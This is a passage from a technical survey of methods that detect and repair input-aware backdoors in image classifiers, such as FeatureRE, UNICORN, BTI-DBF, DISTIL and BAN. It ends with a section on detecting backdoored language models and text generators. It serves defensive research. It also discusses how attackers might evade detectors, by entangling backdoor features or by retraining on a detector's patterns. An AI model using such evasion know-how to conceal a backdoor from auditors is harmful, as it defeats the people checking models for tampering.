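The grey-square backdoor described earlier shows why this might work. Its corner square matches the average brightness of the rest of the picture, which is 90 for the dog photograph and 140 for the truck, so no fixed square works on both. The difference between the square's brightness and that average is 0 for both triggered pictures. If the dog photograph carries the truck's square, the difference is 50 and the backdoor does not fire. The trigger's pixels change from image to image, but this difference is 0 whenever the trigger is present.

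One of the layers in a network that detects such a trigger has to compute something like the difference. More generally, the network gives the same answer for all the attacker's triggered images, so their internal representations must have something in common at some point before the output. A search in feature space looks for what they share.

Shared features just before the model's output are not enough to reveal a backdoor, because ordinary airplane images share features there too. Otherwise the model could not label them all "airplane". A backdoor's shared features should differ in that a small change to the image produces them and they decide the answer whatever else the image shows.

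### Learning the image change and its features together

Wang and colleagues, the UNICORN team, built FeatureRE on this idea in 2022. They cut the model in two at its last convolutional layer, close to the output. The first part, A, turns an image into features, and the second part, B, turns features into class probabilities. The search adjusts a function F, which changes images, and a mask m, which selects features. F is a U-Net, a type of neural network that takes an image and outputs another of the same size. The main loss is

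ℓ(t, B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·p))

This is the Neural Cleanse loss with the mask and pattern applied to features instead of pixels. The pattern p is the average of the selected features over the changed images F(x). The loss is low if the model returns class t whenever p replaces the selected features of an ordinary image.

The changed image must stay close to the original, the selected features must vary little from one changed image to the next, and the mask may select at most 5% of the features. Wang and colleagues call the set of points that share the same values for the selected features a hyperplane, by analogy with three-dimensional space, where fixing one coordinate leaves a flat plane. FeatureRE flags the model if overwriting the selected features sends more than 80% of images to the target class.

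On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE flagged 19 of 20 models with input-aware backdoors and 1 of 20 clean models, using ten clean images per class. ABS flagged three of the same backdoored models, and K-Arm flagged two.

Wang and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of shared features. They took the 3% of inner neurons that mattered most to each backdoor and found that these neurons had similar values on most triggered images. Choosing neurons by their importance to the backdoor makes some agreement likely, so this is weak evidence by itself. Reversing the sign of the features that FeatureRE selected gave stronger evidence. On input-aware models, it cut the attacker's success rate from 92.44% to 0.38%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. A small group of features therefore seems to carry the backdoor even though every image has a different trigger.

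UNICORN, which Wang and colleagues published a year later, applies the mask and pattern in a space that the search itself learns:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p)

φ converts an image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the stamping formula from Neural Cleanse. For the grey-square backdoor, φ could replace the corner's brightness with its difference from the average and leave the other pixels alone. Setting that difference to 0 and converting back would then give each image the right square, 90 for the dog and 140 for the truck, using one mask and one pattern.

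UNICORN trains two U-Nets, one for φ and one for its inverse, together with the mask and pattern. Applying φ and then its inverse must nearly reproduce the image, the mask may cover at most about 10% of the new space, and the triggered image must look similar to the original. The search also combines the model's inner features that seem to carry the trigger from one image with the remaining features from another, and requires the model to still return the target class.

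Without this last condition, the triggers UNICORN recovered worked on an average of 64.56% of unseen images across eight attacks, compared with 94.25% with it. Removing a condition should make it easier to fit the search images, so the drop on unseen images suggests that the condition helps UNICORN avoid triggers that work only on the images used in the search. Adding the same condition to Neural Cleanse raised detection accuracy only from 52.5% to 55% on a backdoor triggered by a photo filter, because a constant pattern in pixels still cannot reproduce a filter.

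Wang and colleagues did not test UNICORN on input-aware backdoors. The closest attack they tested was WaNet. UNICORN flagged 18 of 20 models backdoored with WaNet and 1 of 20 clean ones, while Neural Cleanse flagged 8 of the backdoored models. But WaNet applies the same warp to every image, so this result does not show that UNICORN can recover a rule that matches a trigger to its image.

### Starting from the features behind correct answers

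FeatureRE and UNICORN try each possible target class in turn. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BTI-DBF, which does not need to. The defender has clean images but no triggered ones, so the method starts with the features that the model uses to classify the clean images correctly.

In the first step, the search gives each feature a mask value between 0 and 1. It adjusts the mask so that the model answers correctly using the selected features and wrongly using the rest:

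ℓ(y, B(m·A(x))) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·A(x)))

where y is the correct class of image x. In the second step, it trains a U-Net to change images so that the selected features stay as they were and the remaining features change as much as possible. A limit on how far the image may move prevents the U-Net from simply replacing it. The defender then runs the changed images through the model and takes the most common answer as the target class.

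Neither step uses a target class. If the model has a backdoor, the features that do not help with correct answers should include those that activate the backdoor, and changing them strongly should make the model predict the attacker's class.

Xu and colleagues trained ten input-aware models with different target classes on CIFAR-10 and ran each method five times on each model. BTI-DBF named the right class in all 50 runs, while Neural Cleanse did so in 18% of them, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. BTI-DBF also named the right class every time for input-aware models on GTSRB and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Most of its accuracy depended on the first step, which separates the features. When Xu and colleagues skipped that step and let the U-Net change all the features, BTI-DBF's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 models fell to 22%. Every model in this test had a backdoor, so the results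 do not show how often BTI-DBF would raise a false alarm.

The same experiment is much less flattering to FeatureRE and UNICORN. The table brings together tests on input-aware ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10.

| Search | Test by its own developers | Right target class, Xu and colleagues | Models flagged, *BAN* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | Flagged 19 of 20 | 22% of runs | 15 of 20 |
| UNICORN | No input-aware test | 18% of runs | 11 of 20 |
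| BTI-DBF, original version | Right class in every run | 100% of runs | 19 of 20 |

Part of the disagreement over FeatureRE may come from what each test measures. FeatureRE judges a model by overwriting features inside it, while Xu and colleagues fed the changed images into the model and counted its answers. A search could find features that activate the backdoor without finding an image change that reliably produces them. FeatureRE would then flag the model, but counting answers would fail to identify the target class. Settings also matter. Xu and colleagues ran the rival methods with their defaults, some of which *BAN* found unsuitable. BTI-DBF has the most consistent results of the three on input-aware models.

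### Adding a shift in an inner layer

UMD changes features more simply. Xiang and colleagues designed it for backdoors with several target classes. It searches for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes, then checks whether a trigger found for one pair also works for others. Pairs that belong to the same backdoor share the attacker's trigger, so a trigger found for one of them should work for the rest.

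By default, UMD searches for patterns in pixels. For triggers that warp the image or blend in another picture, Xiang and colleagues instead search for one vector v to add to the features in an inner layer. The model's output becomes B(A(x) + v), where A computes those features from the image x and B computes the output from them. The vector v is the same for every image, but the pixel change that would produce it can differ between images.

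A shared shift is a stronger assumption than FeatureRE's shared values, as the grey-square example shows. Suppose the corner of the dog photograph has brightness 30, which is 60 below its average, and the corner of the truck photograph has brightness 200, which is 60 above its average. The trigger brings both differences to 0, a shift of +60 for the dog and −60 for the truck. Overwriting the difference with 0 works for both pictures, but no single shift does. If a later layer contains a neuron that outputs 1 when the difference is 0 and 0 otherwise, the trigger raises that neuron by 1 in both pictures, and one shift is enough. Whether UMD's approximation holds for an input-aware backdoor therefore depends on the layer.

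An inner-layer search of this kind can also find a shift that no image produces. FeatureRE addresses this by training a change to the input image at the same time, so the feature values it tests come from actual images.

UMD's own tests do not show how well the approximation works for strictly input-aware backdoors. The inner-layer search detected 90% of models with blended triggers in each of four arrangements of source and target classes. UMD also flagged all ten models with ISSBA, which hides a message in image-dependent noise, but Xiang and colleagues specify the inner-layer search only for warps and blended pictures. In the BackdoorBench comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues, UMD scored 58.2% on input-aware CIFAR-10 models and 76.8% on BadNets. The 58.2% score may reflect UMD's default search in pixels.

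### When the shared features are hard to find

BTI-DBF's results also depend on which layer its features come from. With features from the 11th, 13th and 15th layers of a ResNet-18, it identified the target class of input-aware models in 32%, 8% and 16% of runs, compared with 100% at the 17th, the last convolutional layer. For BadNets, it was right at least 94% of the time at every layer tested. A patch can be recognised from a few neighbouring pixels, but an input-aware trigger has to match the rest of the image, and the model may only be able to detect that match near its final layer. FeatureRE fits this pattern less well, since its detection accuracy on input-aware models was already 85% at the 9th layer and rose gradually to 95% at the last.

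An attacker who controls training can also try to mix the backdoor's features with ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE against this by adding a term to the training loss that ties the two together. Detection accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 98% for ordinary BadNets models. The added term also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and the attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.67%. Wang and colleagues take the loss of accuracy as evidence that a good backdoor needs separate features. But they tested only one such attack on their own method, and a determined attacker might find a way to mix the features with less loss of accuracy.

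*BAN* found that feature-space searches can miss simple backdoors, even ones not designed to evade them, because the trigger changes the inner features too little. The original BTI-DBF had caught nearly all the input-aware models, but it flagged 7 of 20 models backdoored with WaNet and none of 20 backdoored with Blend, which overlays a faint picture on the input.

The fault is in BTI-DBF's first step. Its loss is low when the model classifies correctly from the features the mask selects and incorrectly from the rest. A mask that selects every feature meets both conditions without separating anything, because the model works as usual with all its features and cannot classify from the rest, which are all zeros. In a BadNets model with 8,192 features, the mask values added up to 8,054, so the mask selected nearly everything.

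*BAN* repairs the method by adding a penalty on the size of the mask, as Neural Cleanse does for pixels. The total for the BadNets model fell to 2,259, and the repaired method flagged all 20 Blend models and 18 of the 20 WaNet models. The penalty had almost no effect on the total for an input-aware model, which stayed at about 7,900.

*BAN* attributes the contrast to input-aware backdoors having more prominent features than BadNets. The detection results fit this explanation, but the loss figures are less convincing. With the penalty, the features left over in the input-aware model gave a loss of 2.25 on clean images, close to the loss of about 2.30 (ln 10) for a model that spreads its guesses evenly over ten classes. The leftover features may therefore contain too little information to classify anything, without pointing towards the target class. The evidence is better for BppAttack, whose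 trigger is reduced colour depth. Its loss was 2.80, worse than guessing evenly, so the leftover features did push the model towards wrong answers.

A trigger that depends on the input image can leave only a weak signal in the model's features too. SSDT, which *BAN* also tests, computes a trigger from each image, and the trigger works only on images from chosen source classes. The triggered images stay close to ordinary images in feature space, and *BAN* reports that the competing detectors fail against this attack.

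### The price of a more flexible search

Giving a search more freedom makes it more likely to find a backdoor, but also more likely to find an apparent trigger in a clean model. A U-Net takes the whole image as input, so it can learn to give cats the outlines of dogs or to produce a different adversarial perturbation for each image. Requiring shared features does not rule this out, because all the images that a clean model classifies as dogs share features near the output.

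Wang and colleagues showed the trade-off in their tests of FeatureRE on input-aware models by varying the limit on how far the changed image may differ from the original.

| Limit on image change | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.15, the default | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.35 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The differences are only a few models, but both counts rise with the limit, as expected. UNICORN's false alarms on a third of the clean models in the *BAN* tests fit this pattern.

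False alarms are harder to control in FeatureRE and UNICORN than in Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse compares the classes of one model with each other, so if a model is unusually easy to mislead, the masks shrink for every class and none stands out. FeatureRE and UNICORN instead use fixed thresholds for the trigger's success rate, 80% and 90% respectively. A clean model that is easy to mislead can cross such a threshold, so the defender has to know what success rate is normal for similar models.

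UMD has a related problem because it searches each pair of classes separately. A pattern that only has to make the model classify cats as dogs is much easier to find than one that makes it classify everything as dogs. When Xiang and colleagues used only the size of these patterns to detect backdoors, they flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 models. Checking which patterns transfer between pairs reduced this to one. This check relies on patterns that work for more than one pair, which are difficult to find when the backdoor is input-aware.

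It is also unclear what a flexible search has found. A U-Net that takes an image as input can ignore it and add the same pattern every time. If it flags an input-aware model, it may have learned the attacker's rule or found a shared weakness that Neural Cleanse missed. Running the cross-trigger test on the U-Net's changes could distinguish the two, because a change borrowed from another image should usually fail if the U-Net has learned the rule. Xu and colleagues plot inner features for input-aware models and show that the images recovered by FeatureRE and UNICORN lie far from the attacker's real triggered images, so at least those two probably had not learned the rule.

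### DISTIL catches input-aware models with a single pattern

In the comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues, DISTIL did far better on input-aware models than UNICORN and BTI-DBF, whose triggers can change with the image. DISTIL starts from random noise and adds one finished pattern to many images, so its result suggests that a search can do well on these models without changing its trigger for each image.

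DISTIL uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into a realistic image through many small steps. The defender picks a source class and a possible target class. At each step, the suspect classifier supplies the gradient of

log( f_target(x) / f_source(x) )

where the two terms are the probabilities it gives to those classes. The gradient nudges the emerging image towards the target class and away from the source class. The method also adds a little random noise at each step, to disrupt fragile adversarial perturbations. The result counts as a candidate trigger if the classifier assigns it to the target class with high probability, such as 0.95. Otherwise the process starts again, up to a set number of attempts.

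DISTIL searches for a trigger without clean images but uses them to score each candidate. It adds the candidate to held-out images of the source class, subtracts the source class's probability from the target's, and averages the difference. The model's score is the highest average over all source-target pairs. A faster version tries only one source class for each target, the one whose average features are least similar to the target's.

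DISTIL's success is strong evidence that a random start does not prevent a search from exposing an input-aware backdoor. It is weaker evidence that a shared pattern can replace the attacker's triggers, because DISTIL's pattern has to meet a much lower standard than Neural Cleanse's. It only has to work on images from one source class, which resemble one another more than images in general, and it doesn't have to work on 99% of them. Suppose a pattern moves 40% of the images fully to the target class in a backdoored model and leaves the rest in the source class. Its score is 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. If the best pattern for a clean model moves 10%, its score is −0.8. A threshold between the two scores would separate the models perfectly, although neither pattern would come close to meeting Neural Cleanse's standard.

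One possible explanation is that the triggers in these input-aware models were reusable. Mirzaei and colleagues do not rule this out, because they do not report cross-trigger accuracy alongside their detection scores. But Neural Cleanse easily detected the model that Nguyen and Tran trained with reusable triggers, so it should have done better on the BackdoorBench models if such triggers were common there.

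Mirzaei and colleagues suppose instead that even sophisticated backdoored models are biased towards shortcut patterns that transfer between images much better than any pattern in a clean model. These patterns need not resemble the attacker's triggers. Training a model to send thousands of altered images to one class may make that class easier to reach in other ways too, even after cross-trigger training. The success of the shared-pattern search in *Universal Soldier* also supports this explanation. It is the more likely one, but neither result shows whether the shortcut activates the backdoor itself or is a separate weakness.

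To distinguish these possibilities, a tester could train a series of input-aware models that differ only in the share of correctly labelled images carrying borrowed triggers, along with clean models that have the same architecture and settings. She would measure cross-trigger accuracy and DISTIL's score for each model, then compare the inner features of images carrying DISTIL's pattern with those of images carrying the attacker's own triggers.

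| What DISTIL's pattern uses | DISTIL's score as triggers become less reusable | Inner features, compared with real triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable triggers | Falls towards the score of clean models | Similar |
| A shared shortcut into the backdoor | Stays high | Similar |
| A separate weakness of the target class | Stays high | Different |

The clean models need to be matched to the backdoored ones because, in the earlier comparison, the backdoored models came from BackdoorBench but most of the clean ones did not. If the two groups differ in how long or how carefully they were trained, a detector might pick up that difference instead of the backdoor.

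The second outcome would refute Nguyen and Tran's stronger claim, at least within a source class, if the shared pattern were also small and worked on nearly every image. The third would not refute their claim, and would mean that DISTIL detects side effects. An attacker might then remove those side effects by training on DISTIL's patterns with correct labels, while leaving the input-aware backdoor in place.

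## Can a detector or a repair work without the attacker's trigger?

The patterns DISTIL uses to detect models with input-aware backdoors need not resemble the attacker's triggers. Abad and colleagues argue more generally that a backdoor responds to many different patterns, so a defender does not have to recover the one the attacker used.

### Many patterns with the same effect

A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, and its output layer uses only those features. Many different images therefore produce nearly the same features. Abad and colleagues compare this to a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find two files with the same code. A backdoor has no such protection, so two very different changes to an image can have the same effect inside the model.

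To measure that effect, they average the features of clean images and, separately, of the same images with the attacker's trigger. They call the difference between the two averages the backdoor direction. The output layer scores each class by multiplying the features by that class's weights and adding up the results. Moving the features along the backdoor direction adds a lot to the target class's score and little to the others. Any change to an image that moves its features far enough in that direction should therefore make the model predict the target class, whatever the change looks like.

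They checked this on 100 CIFAR-10 images in a BadNets model by shifting the features directly. With no shift, the target class had an average probability of about 7%. At 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves the features, the probability was about 90%, and at the full distance it was close to 100%.

The argument also assumes robustness, meaning that a small random change usually leaves a triggered image with its target label and a clean image with its correct label. Most attackers would want triggered images to be robust, since a trigger has to survive resizing and file compression, and Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack still worked on lightly blurred images. Clean images can be robust to random changes even when a faint trigger, itself a small change, flips their label. This is possible because an image can change in thousands of directions, and nearly all of them can be harmless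 even if a few are not. Input-aware triggers are large, so this issue hardly arises for them.

Robustness alone shows only that slightly altered copies of a trigger also work, and those copies would be about as hard for a search to reach as the original. To argue that different-looking patterns also work, Abad and colleagues expect the trigger to shift most images' features in a similar direction and the network to allow many ways of producing that shift. Both expectations are plausible, but the researchers don't derive either, so their argument falls short of the proof they announce.

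The search for such patterns extends the single-image search by also pushing the features along the backdoor direction, while changing each pixel by at most 32/255. The table shows the percentage of images that input-aware models classified as the target class.

| Dataset | ResNet-18, attacker's trigger | ResNet-18, new patterns | VGG-19, attacker's trigger | VGG-19, new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
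| CIFAR-10 | 88.32 | 92.36 | 91.11 | 97.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.56 | 79.96 | 91.58 | 95.72 |
| TinyImageNet | 96.42 | 63.44 | 94.08 | 70.82 |

On CIFAR-10, the new patterns worked more often than the attacker's own triggers. But a defender could not run this search, because computing the backdoor direction requires images that carry the true trigger. Each pattern is also made for a single image. Abad and colleagues leave finding a pattern that works on many images to future work, and say it would be the strongest evidence for their view.

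It is also doubtful that the patterns used the backdoor. The same search without the backdoor direction did slightly better on the input-aware ResNet-18 models for all three datasets, so the direction was not the reason it succeeded. Abad and colleagues measured how closely the new patterns follow that direction for the other three attacks, but not for the input-aware one. Their explanation of why the patterns work defines the backdoor region as every set of features that the model assigns to the target class. Any successful pattern reaches that region by definition, and so does an ordinary photograph of an airplane if "airplane" is the target.

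The paper concludes that backdoors are easier to detect than people had assumed, but it does not include a detector. To apply the idea, a defender would have to estimate the shift in features using only clean images.

### Estimating the shift from clean images

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, do this with a search that resembles Neural Cleanse but works on the features just before the output layer. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s that sends every clean image to that class when added to its features. For every image i and every other class j, the shift must satisfy

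(wₖ − wⱼ)·(zᵢ + s) ≥ 0

where zᵢ holds the image's features and wₖ holds the weights that the output layer uses to score class k. For each competing class, only the image on which class k trails by most matters, so a ten-class model has nine conditions. Suppose class k trails class j by 6 on its worst image, and the difference between the two classes' weights has length 2. That condition requires a shift of length at least 3. If backdoor training has cut the gap to 2, a shift of length 1 is enough.

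This problem is convex, like the loss in the eight-feature example, so it has a single best solution and the starting values do not matter.

Iwahana and colleagues then flag a class if its shift is unusually small, measured in standard deviations from the average over classes. In the table, the figures for clean models are for the class with the smallest shift, and the other figures are for the attacker's target class.

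| Dataset | Threshold | Clean model | BadNets | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −2.0 | −1.48 | −2.35 | −2.92 |
| GTSRB | −2.0 | −1.52 | −2.77 | −4.65 |
| TinyImageNet | −3.5 | −2.45 | −6.39 | −6.85 |

With ten classes, this measure cannot go below −3, so the input-aware CIFAR-10 model is almost at the limit. On all three datasets, the input-aware backdoor stood out more than any of the other five attacks tested. A change shared by all images can therefore expose such a backdoor if it acts on features instead of pixels. The shift recovered on CIFAR-10 also correlated strongly with the average change that real triggers cause, which Abad and colleagues needed triggered images to compute.

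However, the detection evidence is limited. The results cover one clean model per dataset, and the thresholds differ between datasets, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would raise a false alarm. Iwahana and colleagues also do not report cross-trigger accuracy for their input-aware models.

### Detectors that reconstruct no trigger

Some detectors look for traces of backdoor training other than the trigger. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) measures how strongly a model can favour each class over the others when the image can be anything.

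1. For each class, the detector starts from several random images.
2. It adjusts every pixel to increase the margin, which is the class's score minus the highest score of any other class. It uses the raw scores, before the model converts them to probabilities.
3. It keeps the largest margin reached from any of the starts.
4. It flags the model if one class's largest margin is unusually high compared with the others.

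A trigger has to outweigh everything else in an image, so training a model to respond to it should give the target class an unusually large margin. A detector that looks for this margin needs no clean images and no assumptions about what the trigger looks like.

MM-BD helps test the explanations for Neural Cleanse's failure because it also starts from random values but optimizes one image at a time instead of looking for a shared pattern. In the 2025 BackdoorBench comparison, it scored 65.9% on input-aware CIFAR-10 models, only about 8 points higher than Neural Cleanse, so dropping the shared pattern was not enough to solve the problem. This may be because an input-aware trigger raises the target class's score only when it matches the rest of the image. MM-BD can change the whole image, so it could produce a matching trigger and background, but it may reach a large margin through ordinary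 features of the class first.

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) presents TRODO, which tests a model on images unlike those it was trained to classify. TRODO makes these images by applying three harsh distortions, in random order, to clean images. If the defender has no clean images from the model's task, TRODO distorts images from TinyImageNet instead. A ten-class model should give no class a probability far above 10% on such an image.

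TRODO then adjusts each image separately to raise that highest probability, whichever class it belongs to, within a limit on the total change. The average rise is the model's score. The reasoning is that backdoor training leaves "blind spots", where the model is confident about images that resemble nothing in its normal training data, so a small change can raise its confidence sharply. The defender sets the limit by finding the smallest change that raises a separate clean model's average highest probability to 50%, and uses the same clean model to measure how large a rise is normal.

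In tests that included eight attacks, TRODO was 90.7% accurate when it had some clean images from the model's task and 79.4% accurate without them. TRODO starts from the distorted image instead of random values and makes a separate change to each image, so neither a random start nor a shared pattern can explain why it, too, did worse on input-aware models than on BadNets in the BackdoorBench comparison.

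*BAN* detects backdoors by changing the model instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights by a number close to 1, changing them by up to 30% on CIFAR-10. It starts with random changes and adjusts them over 30 gradient steps to make the model misclassify as many clean images as possible. The errors spread over the classes in a clean model, but many of them fall in the target class in a backdoored model, because the weight changes activate neurons that normally respond to the trigger.

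When Abad and colleagues changed the pixels of images to cause any misclassification, the backdoor's target class was among the least common wrong answers. They warn that defenders cannot take this as a sign that the model is clean.

Repeated searches for BAN's noise gave very different results, which *BAN* attributes to their random starting values. The detector therefore adds a second step, which uses the penalised mask that also repaired BTI-DBF to pick out the features the model needs for correct answers. It removes these and passes the noisy model's remaining features to the output layer. If the answers then concentrate on one class, the detector flags the model. *BAN* calls the masking step a kind of inversion in feature space, but the detector never produces a trigger.

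BAN flagged 59 of 60 CIFAR-10 models with input-aware backdoors and none of 60 clean ones, while Neural Cleanse flagged none of the same backdoored models. BAN also flagged all 20 input-aware models on GTSRB and all ten on each of two larger datasets. Checking a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 model took about 56 seconds because BAN does not search each class in turn. BAN's developers ran these tests themselves, and other backdoor detectors have done much worse when other people tested them.

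MM-BD and TRODO adjust one image at a time, while BAN and the method of Iwahana and colleagues each apply a single change to every image. BAN and Iwahana's method did better on input-aware models, although the test models differed. This fits the idea that the triggers differ in their pixels but rely on the same mechanism inside the network.

### How accurate must a trigger be for repair?

A defender who wants to keep a flagged model can try to remove the backdoor. The usual method, called unlearning, is to add the recovered trigger to clean images, keep their correct labels and train the model a little further on them, so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

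Abad and colleagues tested this method in its best case, with the attacker's real triggers. They retrained each model for five rounds on a set of images, 10% of which carried a trigger. For most attacks, the original trigger's success rate fell close to chance. For input-aware models, unlearning did not fully remove the backdoor. They think this is because each image has its own trigger and the model sees only some of those triggers during repair. But the backdoor was originally trained with triggers on only 5% or 10% of the images and still worked on new ones, so five rounds may have been too few.

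They also tried two repairs that do not need the trigger. One, proposed in *BAN*, retrains the model to answer correctly despite noise in its weights. The other, NAD, trains the model to imitate the inner layers of a clean one. The table shows success rates for input-aware ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10.

| Repair | Attacker's triggers | New patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.32% | 92.36% |
| Retraining with weight noise | 21.13% | 74.22% |
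| Imitating a clean model | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues take the last column as evidence that the backdoor survives repair. As with their other searches, they give no figures for clean models, so it is unclear whether 74% or 85% is unusual.

The 21.13% also looks much worse than the result in *BAN*, where the same repair cut the input-aware attack's success rate from 97.88% to 1.48%. Part of the gap probably comes from how the two papers measure success. Abad and colleagues measured a success rate of about 10% even on clean CIFAR-10 models, presumably because they included the tenth of the images that really belong to the target class. A perfect repair would therefore score about 10% on their measure, but the repaired model still scored about twice that.

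Input-aware backdoors may be easier to remove than to find. In the *BAN* tests, retraining on clean images alone, with no trigger and no noise, cut the attack's success rate to 0.46%. The same treatment left success rates of 87.81% for BadNets and 99.99% for Blend. Matching a trigger to its image may depend on an arrangement of weights that further training easily disturbs, though nobody tested this explanation. Retraining on clean images was less effective on a Swin transformer, a newer type of image classifier, where the input-aware attack still worked 54.63% of the time, compared with 9.8% after retraining with weight noise.

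The results in *Isolate Trigger* support recovering the trigger accurately. The paper compares recovered triggers with the originals for six combinations of attack and dataset, then uses the recovered triggers for unlearning. Across the six, the closer the match, the lower the attack's success rate after unlearning. The closest match had an average pixel difference of 0.0026 and left the attack with a success rate of 0.04%, while the poorest had a difference of 0.2897 and left a success rate of 2.60%.

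That pattern is suggestive, but the two poorest matches were for a wave covering the whole image, which may be harder to remove however accurately the defender recovers it. A better test would be to repair copies of one model using more and less accurate versions of the same trigger. Repair using even the poorest match also removed nearly all of the attack. *Isolate Trigger* cites earlier work in which unlearning with random images as triggers cut attack success rates below 30%, provided the defender knew the target class.

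None of its attacks computes a trigger from the image. The closest is a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a smile, which looks different on each face. Repair reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to 1.78%.

For input-aware models, the repair by Iwahana and colleagues is more informative. They add the target class's shift to the features of clean images and train the model to give the correct labels anyway, so they never need a trigger in pixels. The table compares this with fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then retrains on clean images. The last column is for a version that uses a randomly chosen class's shift at each training step instead of identifying the target class. All figures are success rates for the attacker's own input-aware triggers on ResNet-18 models.

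| Dataset | Before repair | Fine-pruning | Target class's shift | Random class's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.81% | 0.32% | 0.38% | 1.89% |
| GTSRB | 97.22% | 75.58% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.39% | 0.09% | 2.39% | 20.23% |

Repair with the target class's shift worked better than fine-pruning on GTSRB, where fine-pruning left most of the backdoor in place. On the other two datasets, fine-pruning worked at least as well, without any estimate of what the trigger does. Knowing the target class mattered most on TinyImageNet, probably because a random choice among 200 classes rarely picks the right one. The repair with the target class's shift lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of the three datasets.

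So a defender can remove an input-aware backdoor without recovering any of its triggers, at least when removal is tested with the attacker's own triggers. Iwahana and colleagues did not search their repaired models for new patterns. Such a search would have to compare repaired models with clean ones to show whether any of the backdoor remained.

### The same difficulty in text

A backdoor in a language classifier can be triggered by a writing style or sentence structure instead of a fixed word, so the attacker rewrites each text differently to activate it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIBE*, consider such triggers extremely hard to reconstruct and, like BAN, look for a change to the model's weights instead. Their detector changes the weights in one layer until the model assigns a few texts from one class to a suspected target class. It then checks whether the same change also moves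 other texts from the original class to the target. In a backdoored model it usually does, because the new weights activate the backdoor without a trigger, whereas in a clean model the effect carries over less well. Across 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean models, the average F1 score was above 0.95, where the maximum is 1 and both missed backdoors and false alarms lower the score. The method also detected text generators trained to produce toxic language, but Zeng and colleagues say it is hard to extend to generators whose backdoor always produces the same text.
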